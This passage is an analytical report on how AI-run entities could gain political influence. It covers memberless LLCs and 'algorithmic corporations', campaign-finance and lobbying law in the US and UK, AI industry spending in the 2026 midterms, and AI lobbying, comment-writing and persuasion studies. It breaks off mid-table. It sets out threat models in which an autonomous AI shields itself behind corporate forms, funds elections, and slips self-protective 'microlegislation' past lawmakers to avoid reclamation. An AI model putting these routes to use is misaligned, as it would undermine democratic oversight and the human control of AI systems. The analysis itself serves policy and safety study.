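Some of the directors' resistance was justified. They steadily opposed the Company's conquests of large parts of India under two governors-general, Lord Wellesley and Lord Hastings, even though each conquest created more posts for them to fill. They appointed an average of 134 army cadets a year between 1793 and 1797, and 338 a year between 1798 and 1805, when Wellesley was in charge. Philips takes their opposition as proof that a desire for patronage did not drive their policy.

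He may give the directors slightly too much credit. Wars also ran up debts, which the directors had good reason to fear, and for most of the period the ministers at the Board opposed expansion too. He also blames the directors for keeping to a policy of non-intervention in the Indian states long after it had become absurd, which in his view caused unnecessary misery. But he makes a strong case that they slowed the conquest of India, and that presidents of the Board, who usually knew little about the country, needed somebody to check them.

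A dispute over a debt in the kingdom of Oudh shows how useful that check could be. Two Calcutta bankers had lent money to its ruler in 1794 at 30% interest. Their agent in England, a member of Parliament named Michael Prendergast, persuaded Grant, who sat on the Board, that the debt was just. In 1832 Grant told the directors to send a despatch pressing the King of Oudh to pay it with some forty years of interest, more than £1 million in all. Almost all the directors objected that the claim was probably bogus and that the Company would soon be collecting such debts all over India. Grant applied for a court order against them, and a group led by the director Henry Tucker said they would go to prison rather than sign the despatch. In the Arcot affair the directors had protested and then signed, but this time they held out, and Grant gave up in 1834.

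### What weakened the interest

The outports' campaigns ended the Company's trade, and the opening of the Indian trade also gave its rivals influence over its directors. After 1813 private merchants bought India stock and began to elect directors, and by 1830 they had the support of 14 of the 24 directors. Philips thinks this group was probably not averse to an open China trade, which would explain why the directors defended their monopoly so feebly. Several of the merchants' banking and trading houses in Calcutta failed between 1830 and 1832. These failures ended the merchants' hold on the Court of Directors and left it divided just as Grant presented his terms.

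The Reform Act of 1832 further weakened the East India interest in Parliament. It abolished or took a seat from 13 boroughs that together had 16 East India members. In the general election that followed, 21 East India candidates lost, and the interest fell to 45 members.

The abolished boroughs explain only a small part of the decline. The East India interest lost 58 members between its peak of 103 in 1806 and the election of 1832. It lost 41 of them by 1830 and another nine at the election of 1831, before the Reform Act passed. The 1832 election, the first under the new system, reduced the total by only eight. Since 16 members had sat for the affected boroughs, the interest must have found other seats for some of them or gained members elsewhere.

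The campaign for reform may have hurt the East India interest more than the new electoral map did. About 30 of the 53 East India members elected in 1831 opposed the bill, and voters already disliked the Company as a monopolist. The Company had also been producing fewer nabobs for years. Charles Metcalfe and John Malcolm, two of its best-known servants, often complained that nobody could now make enough money in its service to win and keep a seat in Parliament.

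Joseph Hume, who had made a fortune in India, saw that the end of purchased seats would leave Parliament with few members who knew India. He proposed that Calcutta elect four members and Bombay, Madras and Ceylon two each, but the Commons ignored him.

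## Whether AI-run entities could fund elections

An AI-run entity might pay for legislators' campaigns, though it could not buy itself a seat in Parliament as the nabobs did. It would need money of its own and, since no AI system is a legal person, a company to hold that money. Some American states set few rules about who has to make a company's decisions.

### A company with no members

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American form of business whose owners, called members, are not personally responsible for its debts. Its internal rules come mostly from a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019) argued in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that these two features let a person set up a company that no human owns or runs. The founder creates an LLC with herself as its only member and has it adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular piece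 of software decides. She then transfers the computers and the rights in the software to the company and withdraws. The LLC now has no members, but it can still own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued.

Bayern claims only that it can have these basic capacities. He sets aside constitutional rights such as free speech, but a company's power to spend money on elections rests on the First Amendment.

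Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, thinks the plan fails when the founder withdraws. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and Scherer argues that a company with no members no longer fits the definition. Bayern answers that a definition does not override the rules that directly address memberless companies. Under the uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but he reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even a dissolved company still exists while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit.

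As Bayern acknowledges, the drafters of such rules had the more modest aim of letting lawyers keep "shelf" companies ready for later use. His reading of the statutes is careful, but a judge might well distinguish an empty company waiting for an owner from a working one that will never have one.

Bayern also describes methods that do not depend on this point. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or she could keep human members but make them powerless. In his example, an LLC pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to become members, and its operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The company pays 20 of them a little more to vote no every time. That leaves at most 980 votes for any change, so those 20 members can veto every attempt to override the software. Only one state would need to allow such arrangements,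 because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, wrote that the survival of the human race might depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* summarises his worries as evasion of responsibility, illicit activity and damage to democratic control. It also suggests that rules requiring companies to disclose their owners, such as the US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, have met part of the concern. But in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so the rules now do much less there. Bayern defers discussion of the dangers, but points out that states could still regulate, sue or dissolve such a company, and that legislatures could repeal the statutes that make it possible. However, an entity with allies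 in the legislature would have a good chance of preventing a repeal.

### Algorithmic corporations

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires corporate directors to be natural persons, meaning humans. A corporation there could follow an AI system's advice on everything, but people would still have to sit on the board and be responsible for what it approved.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new form without that requirement, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. The owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which its human owner would initially give to an AI manager. The manager could use it to do anything the law allowed and could delegate limited powers to other AI systems. All acts carrying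 the certificate, and only those, would count as the A-corp's own. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested.

This would make political spending by AI systems easier to trace than Bayern's memberless LLC would. It would not prevent the spending, because the certificate would cover a payment to a political committee like any other lawful payment. The proposal's answer to the fear that successful A-corps would come to control much of the economy is that people would still elect representatives and regulate AI, and could tax A-corps or keep them out of critical sectors. That answer is reasonable as long as A-corps have little influence over the representatives. If they could fund elections on a large scale, the proposal would depend on a legislature that they had an interest in capturing.

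### The bans on AI personhood

Several states have tried to settle the matter by declaring that AI can never be a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Four of those states had enacted one by September 2026: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) identifies the Tennessee law as Senate Bill 837.

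The other proposals had not become law by then. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Oklahoma's House passed its version 94 to 2 in March, and South Carolina and Washington also had bills. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from legal personhood, and Missouri's *HB 1769* is similar.

The four laws would do little to stop an AI-run entity, because the AI could act through a company, which is already a legal person. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, found that both Idaho and Utah wrote exceptions into their laws so that corporations would stay legal persons. AI Frontiers notes that the laws do not address whether non-persons may run corporations. Some of the newer bills would do more, since they would also forbid AI systems to own property or hold corporate office. An LLC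 might still escape these bills if its operating agreement required it to follow a program's output, because the program would hold no office.

### What American law lets a company spend

Congress first banned corporations from giving money to federal candidates in 1907. A corporation can set up a political action committee, or PAC, and pay its running costs, but the PAC's contributions must come from individuals' voluntary donations. The corporation may ask its shareholders, its managers and their families for donations at any time, but its other employees only twice a year. The PAC can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. A company without members or staff would have nobody to ask for donations.

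The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these rules, treats an LLC according to how it is taxed. An LLC taxed as a corporation cannot give to candidates. If an LLC is taxed as a partnership, its gift also counts as a gift from its members, and each member's share counts toward that member's own limit, which was $3,500 per candidate per election in 2025–26. If an LLC has one human member and has not chosen to be taxed as a corporation, the whole gift counts as that member's. These rules stop people from using LLCs to get around the limits, but they work only if the FEC can attribute the gift to a member. The FEC would probably bar Bayern's memberless LLC from giving to candidates, although its regulations make no provision for such an LLC.

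Companies have much more freedom to spend independently of candidates. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot limit a corporation's independent spending on elections because the First Amendment protects it. A company can buy any number of advertisements urging people to vote for a candidate, as long as it does not coordinate them with the campaign.

The judges were thinking of companies made up of people. They defended the right of citizens, and of "associations of citizens", to engage in political speech. A memberless LLC is not an association of anybody, so a court could decide the ruling does not cover it. But the judges also objected to restricting speech because of who the speaker is, and stressed the public's interest in hearing it. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, describes a similar argument by the chatbot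 company Character.AI. When parents sued it over their son's suicide, its lawyers told the court that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". In 2025 the judge in that case declined, at an early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Ehrett thinks the easiest way for AI to gain such rights in practice is through a company that already has them. An A-corp with human owners would be such a company.

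A few months after *Citizens United*, a federal appeals court allowed unlimited donations to committees that only spend independently of candidates, which became known as super PACs. A super PAC must register with the FEC and appoint a treasurer, who signs its reports and can be personally liable for breaking the rules. It must publish the name and address of everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, and report large spending within a day or two. But the named donor may be a company, and the report doesn't have to show who or what decided to make the donation. An AI-run company could therefore appear as an ordinary corporate donor. Using the company to hide the real source of someone else's money would be illegal, but that rule would not apply to money the company had earned itself.

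The ban on foreign money also depends on identifying the people behind a decision. Foreign nationals may not spend money on federal, state or local elections, directly or through someone else. They include individuals who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, as well as foreign governments, parties and companies. FEC rules also bar foreign nationals from taking part in a company's decisions about election spending. The American subsidiary of a foreign firm can therefore spend only if it uses money earned in the United States and leaves the decision to citizens or permanent residents.

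An AI system has no nationality, so if a Delaware LLC let a Chinese-made model decide how to spend money the company had earned in America, the model would not be a foreign national under the definition. A foreign owner who told the model which candidates to support would clearly break the law. The law is much less clear if the model's developer had shaped its political leanings in training without giving it an instruction about an election.

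### The United Kingdom

British law is more permissive than American law in one respect, because a company can give any amount directly to a party or candidate. Under the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, a company that gives a party more than £500 must be registered and incorporated in the UK and do business there. The main restriction is on spending. A party contesting every seat in Great Britain can spend about £34 million on its national campaign in the year before a general election, so unlimited donations are worth less to it than they would be in America.

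Bayern's methods would work badly in Britain, though. The Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity. The Act also generally prevents a company from being a member of its own holding company, which rules out the simplest way for two companies to own each other. A human director could still approve everything an AI system proposed, and the resulting donation would look like any other. In 2025 the government proposed requiring companies to show enough UK income to cover their donations. This would stop shell companies but not an AI-run business with real customers.

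### Montana's attempt to take the power away

In November 2026 Montana voters approved a broader restriction, which applies to companies whether people or AI systems run them. The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* is based on the principle that a company has only the powers the state gives it. The initiative removes the power to spend money for or against candidates, parties and ballot questions from every "artificial person", including corporations, LLCs, partnerships, trusts and non-profits. It also covers companies from other states that do business in Montana, which includes financing political spending there. Individuals, political committees and news organisations keep their existing rights.

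A company that breaks the rule loses its privileges under Montana law, including limited liability. To regain them, it must pay as much as it spent, whether or not its side won, and promise to comply in future. The penalty is weaker for companies formed outside Montana, because Montana can't remove limited liability granted by another state, such as Delaware.

The initiative would apply to an A-corp and to a memberless LLC without anyone having to prove that an AI system made the decision, which is an advantage over rules that depend on identifying a human owner. An A-corp could still pay dividends to its owners, who could then decide for themselves whether to donate as individuals.

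The law's survival is doubtful. KPAX reported that the state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected an earlier version before it reached the ballot because it made more than one substantive change to the constitution in a single amendment. Winger (2026), in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*, records that the final version passed with 65% of the vote and that several non-profit corporations and the Montana Republican Party sued on election day. According to Mabie (2026), in *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*, they filed at 11:15 p.m., before the Associated Press had called the result. The initiative makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing it, but Ambarian (2026), in *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*, reports that his office will not defend it. The initiative is due to take effect on 1 January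 2027.

Supporters of the plan, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), argue that *Citizens United* concerned limits on a power corporations already had, and that a state need not grant that power. The Supreme Court may not accept the distinction. In 2012 it struck down an older Montana ban on corporate spending, and it wrote in *Citizens United* that a state cannot require corporations to give up free speech in return for the benefits of incorporation. A narrower law covering only companies without human members might have a better chance, because no person would be giving up their own speech.

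### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 midterm elections, human executives, investors and political consultants decided where the AI industry's money went. They chose the candidates and approved the advertisements, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI-run entities.

The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First Action. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action supports candidates who want stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million.

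Sledge (2026) tracked the spending through FEC records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises his figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42%, for or against Alex Bores in a single Democratic primary in New York. Bores had written a state bill to regulate AI. Leading the Future opposed him, and Public First's side supported him. He lost in June, and said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

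Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election, on which it had spent $7.4 million by 26 October, with $34 million still in the bank. Only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke the disclosure rules. Election money can therefore be hard to trace even when the treasurers and donors are human.

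The industry's candidates did badly in competitive races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported also lost. Public First, which was not a neutral observer, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together. By the morning after the election, their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Much of this was probably cryptocurrency money, since the AI groups had put little into contested races a week earlier. White later pointed out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that the groups'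 perfect record in safe races meant little, because those candidates were going to win anyway.

The losses do not show clearly what the money could do either. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, so Republicans in close races would have struggled with or without AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger about data centres helped the Democrats, and advertisements paid for by the AI industry may have been a poor response to it. Election results also do not show whether the money frightened anyone. A state legislator who watched the Bores race might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, which would help the industry even if every candidate it supported had lost.

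### What political money buys

An East India Company man with £4,000 could buy a seat in Parliament, whereas a modern donor pays for advertisements that voters can ignore. Researchers have long tried to measure what donors get for their money, and most have found that it is less than the public tends to assume.

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder asked why companies did not spend far more if donations could buy policy. In 2000 the defence industry and its employees gave about $24 million to candidates and parties, less than 0.02% of the roughly $134 billion the government spent on defence procurement. If the donations had secured even a small part of that business, the return would have been enormous, and rival firms should have donated more to compete for it. Legal limits do not explain why companies gave so little, because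 most PAC donations were far below the maximum and companies could at the time give unlimited sums to the parties.

The three researchers also reviewed about 40 earlier studies of whether PAC donations changed how members of Congress voted. In roughly three quarters of the tests, the donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push votes away from what the donors wanted. The researchers concluded that a member's party, own beliefs and constituents explained votes much better. Most campaign money came from individuals in fairly small amounts, and the researchers argue that these donors gave because they enjoyed taking part in politics, much as people give to charity.

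This explanation would not apply to an AI-run entity, which would presumably have no taste for politics and would give only if it expected something in return. The evidence on votes is more relevant. If a person's donation rarely changes a vote, there is no obvious reason why the same donation from an AI-run company should do better. But the studies mostly covered ordinary PAC donations before super PACs existed, and they covered only votes that took place. They could easily have missed donations that kept a bill from reaching a vote, or that changed a minor clause few people cared about.

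Donations seem to buy access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran a randomised experiment with a political organisation seeking support for a bill. The organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district. Everyone who would attend had donated to political campaigns. The organisation told a random third of the offices that the attendees were local donors and told the rest only that they were local constituents.

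The member of Congress or the chief of staff was available for 2.4% of the meetings when the office expected constituents and 12.5% when it expected donors. If a wider group of senior staff is included, offices expecting donors provided a senior meeting between three and four times as often. The offices told about the donations were chosen at random, so the difference cannot come from donors being better connected or more persuasive. However, the percentages represent only about 8 of the 64 offices that expected donors and 3 of the 127 that expected constituents, and even known donors usually failed to get a senior meeting. The experiment also did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's position on the bill.

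The offices were responding to donors who could also vote in the district. An AI-run entity could give much more than these donors had, but it would have no vote and would probably need to send a person to the meeting.

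## Lobbying and the drafting of laws by AI

Lobbyists do much of their work outside meetings with legislators. They read bills, estimate what each would cost a client, write amendments and work out who might support them. AI systems can now do a good deal of this, so an AI-run entity could lobby for itself with very few people.

### The tasks of lobbying

Lobbyists must first find the bills that matter to their clients. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), John Nay, a researcher on law and AI, tested whether an OpenAI model from late 2022 could identify which bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. When the model labeled a bill relevant, it also drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. Most of the bills were irrelevant, so a program that labeled every bill irrelevant would have scored fairly well. The model did somewhat better than that,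 and its predecessor did worse. Nay did not test whether the letters could persuade anyone.

Researchers now use language models for similar reading on a large scale. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used them to identify 301,892 requirements in 17,198 rules proposed by US federal agencies, and to match these with points from public comments. People who checked samples of the models' work agreed with 95% of it. A company could use the same methods to find the requirements that affect it, though someone would still have to decide which ones to contest.

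There is less evidence that AI models can predict what a bill would do to a company. A model can estimate the cost of a new tax if it has the company's accounts, as an AI-run entity would. Predicting how rivals, courts and officials will react is much harder, and a human client would want an economist or lawyer to check the answer before spending money based on it.

Drafting is probably easier to automate, because models can learn from the bills and amendments that governments publish in bulk. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made this point in *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023), on the blog Schneier on Security. Only a legislator can introduce the draft.

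Schneier and Sanders suggested choosing whom to approach by treating legislators, donors and lobbyists as points in a network. A model could learn from past cases how likely a donation of a given size was to change a vote. They called the full-scale use of such tools theoretical but plausible. Most studies have found that donations rarely change votes, so this calculation may not be very useful. Public records show which legislators are likely allies, but a former member of Congress may also know things that the records leave out, such as which legislators are tired of the committee chairman.

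AI systems still have clear weaknesses in supplying arguments. Spangher and colleagues asked models how proposed rules should change and compared the answers with comments people had sent to the agencies. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched a human comment. The models' criticisms were broader than people's, with fewer citations and specific details. Most models also leaned towards the government's view. They agreed with up to 68% of the claims in government comments but as few as 26% of those from labour unions, and telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not remove the bias. Feedback that matched no human comment was not necessarily bad, because a model might raise a good point that people had missed. But a union that used one of these models without checking its work could submit a weak version of its case.

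Models are better at identifying sources. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 search the web to identify 2,714 cited sources that simpler methods had failed to classify. The model gave high-confidence answers for half of them. The researchers checked 623 of those answers, and 620 were correct.

The last task is keeping up contact. Software can write to every legislator's office each week and record every reply, but staff may well ignore the messages. Schneier and Sanders concluded that AI tools could not supply access or money, and would therefore mostly help people who already had both. An AI-run entity with a profitable business would have the money and could hire a well-connected person to get access.

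### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if their job is to buy votes or change minds. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered an explanation in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). In their theory, a legislator cares about several policies but has limited time and staff to divide among them. A lobbyist gives her information, political intelligence and labour that are useful for only one of those policies, so she can do more on it without doing less on the others.

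Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 50 on farming and 50 on health. A farm group then does 20 hours of research and drafting for her. She can now put 70 hours into farming, or move ten of her own staff's hours to health so that each subject gets 60. Farming gets more hours in both cases, although nobody has changed her opinion about it. An opponent would not use the same help.

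The theory fits much everyday lobbying, where the scarce resource is skilled labour. It does not cover every case, since the East India directors' reports of 1793 changed Henry Dundas's mind.

If AI lets everyone do this work at little cost, a lobbyist's offer of 20 hours of research is worth less to a legislator, whose office can do the same work in an afternoon. Groups that could never afford a lobbyist can also produce a decent brief. Something similar seems to be happening in the courts. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined federal civil complaints filed by people without a lawyer and found a substantial rise in drafts with features typical of AI writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths. These features cannot establish whether a particular person used AI.

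Cheap AI labour could help the people who oversee lobbying as well. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could let courts, Congress and the public question enormous official records at low cost. One of its examples is the recent revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air. The agency took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Hardly anyone outside the agency could check work on that scale by hand.

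These gains would not give everyone equal influence, because a committee can still consider only so many amendments. If every interest group sends ten times as many good ones, busy staff will probably read those from people they know. Private information would also remain valuable. An AI-run entity would have no great advantage in drafting over a legislator with the same tools, but it might know things about its own business that the legislator could not find out, much as the Company did about India.

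### Microlegislation

The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes in ways that are hard to see. According to Schneier and Sanders, she studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform, that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and donations of 866 lobbying groups. Some of the groups' comments had gone directly into amendments. She also found that an amendment was more likely to pass if the groups behind it had given money to senators on the committee. This may be partly because groups tend to give to senators who already agree with them.

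Schneier and Sanders give the example of a 2013 Massachusetts bill that would have restricted the commercial use of data about schoolchildren who used online services. The bill existed because Microsoft's lobbyists, who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms, had asked for it, though privacy campaigners also had good reason to like it. A whole bill is bigger than most microlegislation, but this one used the same method of hiding a private purpose behind a worthy public one.

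They feared that AI would make this much easier. One system would generate possible changes to a bill and predict whether a human reader would notice what each one did. Another would estimate how much each change would profit the client, and a third would plan how to get the best changes passed. A team of lobbyists might need weeks to do this for one bill, while software could do it for every state legislature at once.

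Opponents can also use AI to read bills. Google had good reason to examine the Massachusetts bill, and a model could now find such a clause within minutes. The danger is greater when a change does a little harm to everyone, because nobody in particular has a reason to look for it. For example, an AI-run entity trying to avoid reclamation might seek a clause requiring a full court hearing before officials could freeze a company's accounts. This would look like an ordinary protection of property, and many human-run businesses would support it.

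The remedies Schneier and Sanders propose would also work against human lobbyists. Legislatures could limit each bill to one subject, instead of passing bills of several thousand pages against a deadline, and allow more time between an amendment and the vote.

### AI-written comments

Federal agencies fill in the details of many American laws. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before issuing the final version. Commenters don't need an appointment or a vote, so commenting is one of the easiest ways for an AI-run entity to try to influence the law.

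Good comments can change a rule. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026. Agencies took up a comment's wording about 11% of the time when it concerned a provision they later rewrote, and 26% of the time when it concerned a provision they added. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because a language model identified the cases of borrowed wording and people who checked 70 of them confirmed only 80%. Agency staff may also have arrived at some of the same words independently. But a study of 854 rules by Love, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text.

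Submitting large numbers of comments seems to achieve much less. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, so faking comments in bulk was already easy years before ChatGPT. Earlier research cited by Tran and colleagues found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules. That could change if AI makes every fake comment different and well informed, because agencies currently discount such campaigns partly by grouping near-identical letters.

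Letters may more easily influence a local agency that receives few of them. In spring 2026, staff at the air pollution agency for the San Francisco Bay Area recommended a one-year delay to a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The agency had received dozens of emails complaining about the cost. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a business group called the Bay Area Council had paid a software company that uses AI, and that at least 85 of the emails came from that company. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people named as senders who said they had not authorised the emails, according to *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (Entangled Text, 2026).

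This campaign certainly happened, but the headlines overstate what it shows about AI. Entangled Text calls the emails form letters, which people can write without AI. Green says regulators took note of the local opposition, but that does not prove the emails caused the delay. People also paid for the campaign and chose its aim.

A study by Tran and colleagues, published in November 2026, examined the evidence commenters give regulators. The researchers analysed 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal consultations about AI, leaving out short submissions and mass campaigns. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone.

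That is reassuring only about this one channel. Counting citations does not measure their quality, and a company may give regulators data from its own systems without citing anything, or make its case in private meetings. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency valued comments with data and technical recommendations. An AI-run entity could supply plenty of both. At least seven federal agencies already use AI tools to help analyse the comments they receive.

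### Anthropic's draft bill

In 2026 Anthropic, a company run by people, drafted a bill that would have governed it. In June the company had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous AI models. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic then sent the draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published the text on 16 October.

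Most of the critics complained that the draft was too weak. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would check developers' models, and the developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on AI safety.

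Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how doing so might harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set standards of its own, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on the risks of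 automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) prints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that policymakers had asked what the company's proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said courts should guard against its abuse, but that the standard should not be so high that the power was never used. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised to rewrite the section on state laws, which he called "not precise enough".

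Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He argued that the government should be able to take a model down first and litigate afterwards, because some AI mistakes would be impossible to undo. He said it had already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5, but without a proper procedure. Anthropic therefore had a legitimate reason to want protection from arbitrary orders, as well as a commercial reason to make orders rare.

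Anthropic has since changed its position further. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for AI legislation on 30 November. According to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he admitted a week later that the draft should not have looked like a complete bill and that it overrode too much state law. He said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed. The criticism probably contributed to this change, and the election may have too, since it had just given control of Congress to a party more interested in regulating AI.

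Dickinson would see the episode as a reason to avoid special laws for new technologies, since large technology firms are likely to shape them. He prefers general law, such as liability for harm. Cimino said the draft preserved the states' common law on liability. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, so they are little help against a risk of mass deaths.

Offering a draft law is ordinary lobbying, and the East India directors were allowed to criticise Pitt's bill in draft in 1784. Anthropic's draft was not legislative capture, because Congress had not enacted it. It is more worrying that outside critics saw the draft only because someone leaked it.

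### What disclosure laws would reveal

The main federal lobbying law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, would not have required Anthropic to publish its draft. Registered lobbyists must report their clients, their fees, the bills they worked on, and the chambers or agencies they contacted, but they do not have to name the legislators they met or submit what they wrote.

The Act would work even less well if AI did the lobbying. It defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying. An AI system is probably not an individual under this definition. A company that lobbies for itself has to register only if it employs a lobbyist, so an AI-run company could perhaps write to every member of Congress without registering. Human employees could also fall below the 20% threshold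 if AI took over their research and preparation, which count as lobbying time.

If the entity hired a human lobbying firm, the firm would normally have to name it as the client. On the registration form, the firm would also have to disclose certain foreign owners and other organisations that help to pay for and direct the lobbying. It would not have to disclose whether people run the client, so an AI-run company would look like any other. Written comments on a proposed federal rule and campaigns that urge the public to write to Congress do not count as lobbying contacts.

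Schneier and Sanders noted in 2023 that North Dakota required lobbying reports only once a year, often too late to affect a decision, and that nine states did not make lobbyists report their pay. In the Bay Area case, lobbying disclosures showed that Chevron had given the Council about $150,000 during the quarter of the campaign, but not what the money was for, and the Council would not tell Green.

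Britain's statutory register would reveal even less. It covers only consultants whom clients pay to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants. Companies that lobby for themselves do not have to register, and neither do consultants who contact only ordinary members of Parliament.

Legislatures could partly fix this by requiring any company that spends more than a set amount on lobbying to register, whether a person or a program does the lobbying. To identify an AI-run entity, they would also have to ask who can overrule the company's decisions, and how often that person has done so.

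## AI persuasion of lawmakers and voters

An AI-run entity with a well-drafted amendment would still need legislators to support the amendment. It could try to persuade legislators and their staff, or try to persuade voters, who might then pressure their representatives. Nearly all the large experiments on AI persuasion have used members of the public, so the evidence about voters is much better than the evidence about lawmakers.

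### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) tested leading AI models against several groups of people. Paid survey participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

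Most of the human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The best performer in each group, except the ordinary survey workers, won £1,000. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals that everyone would argue for, and each spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

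| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
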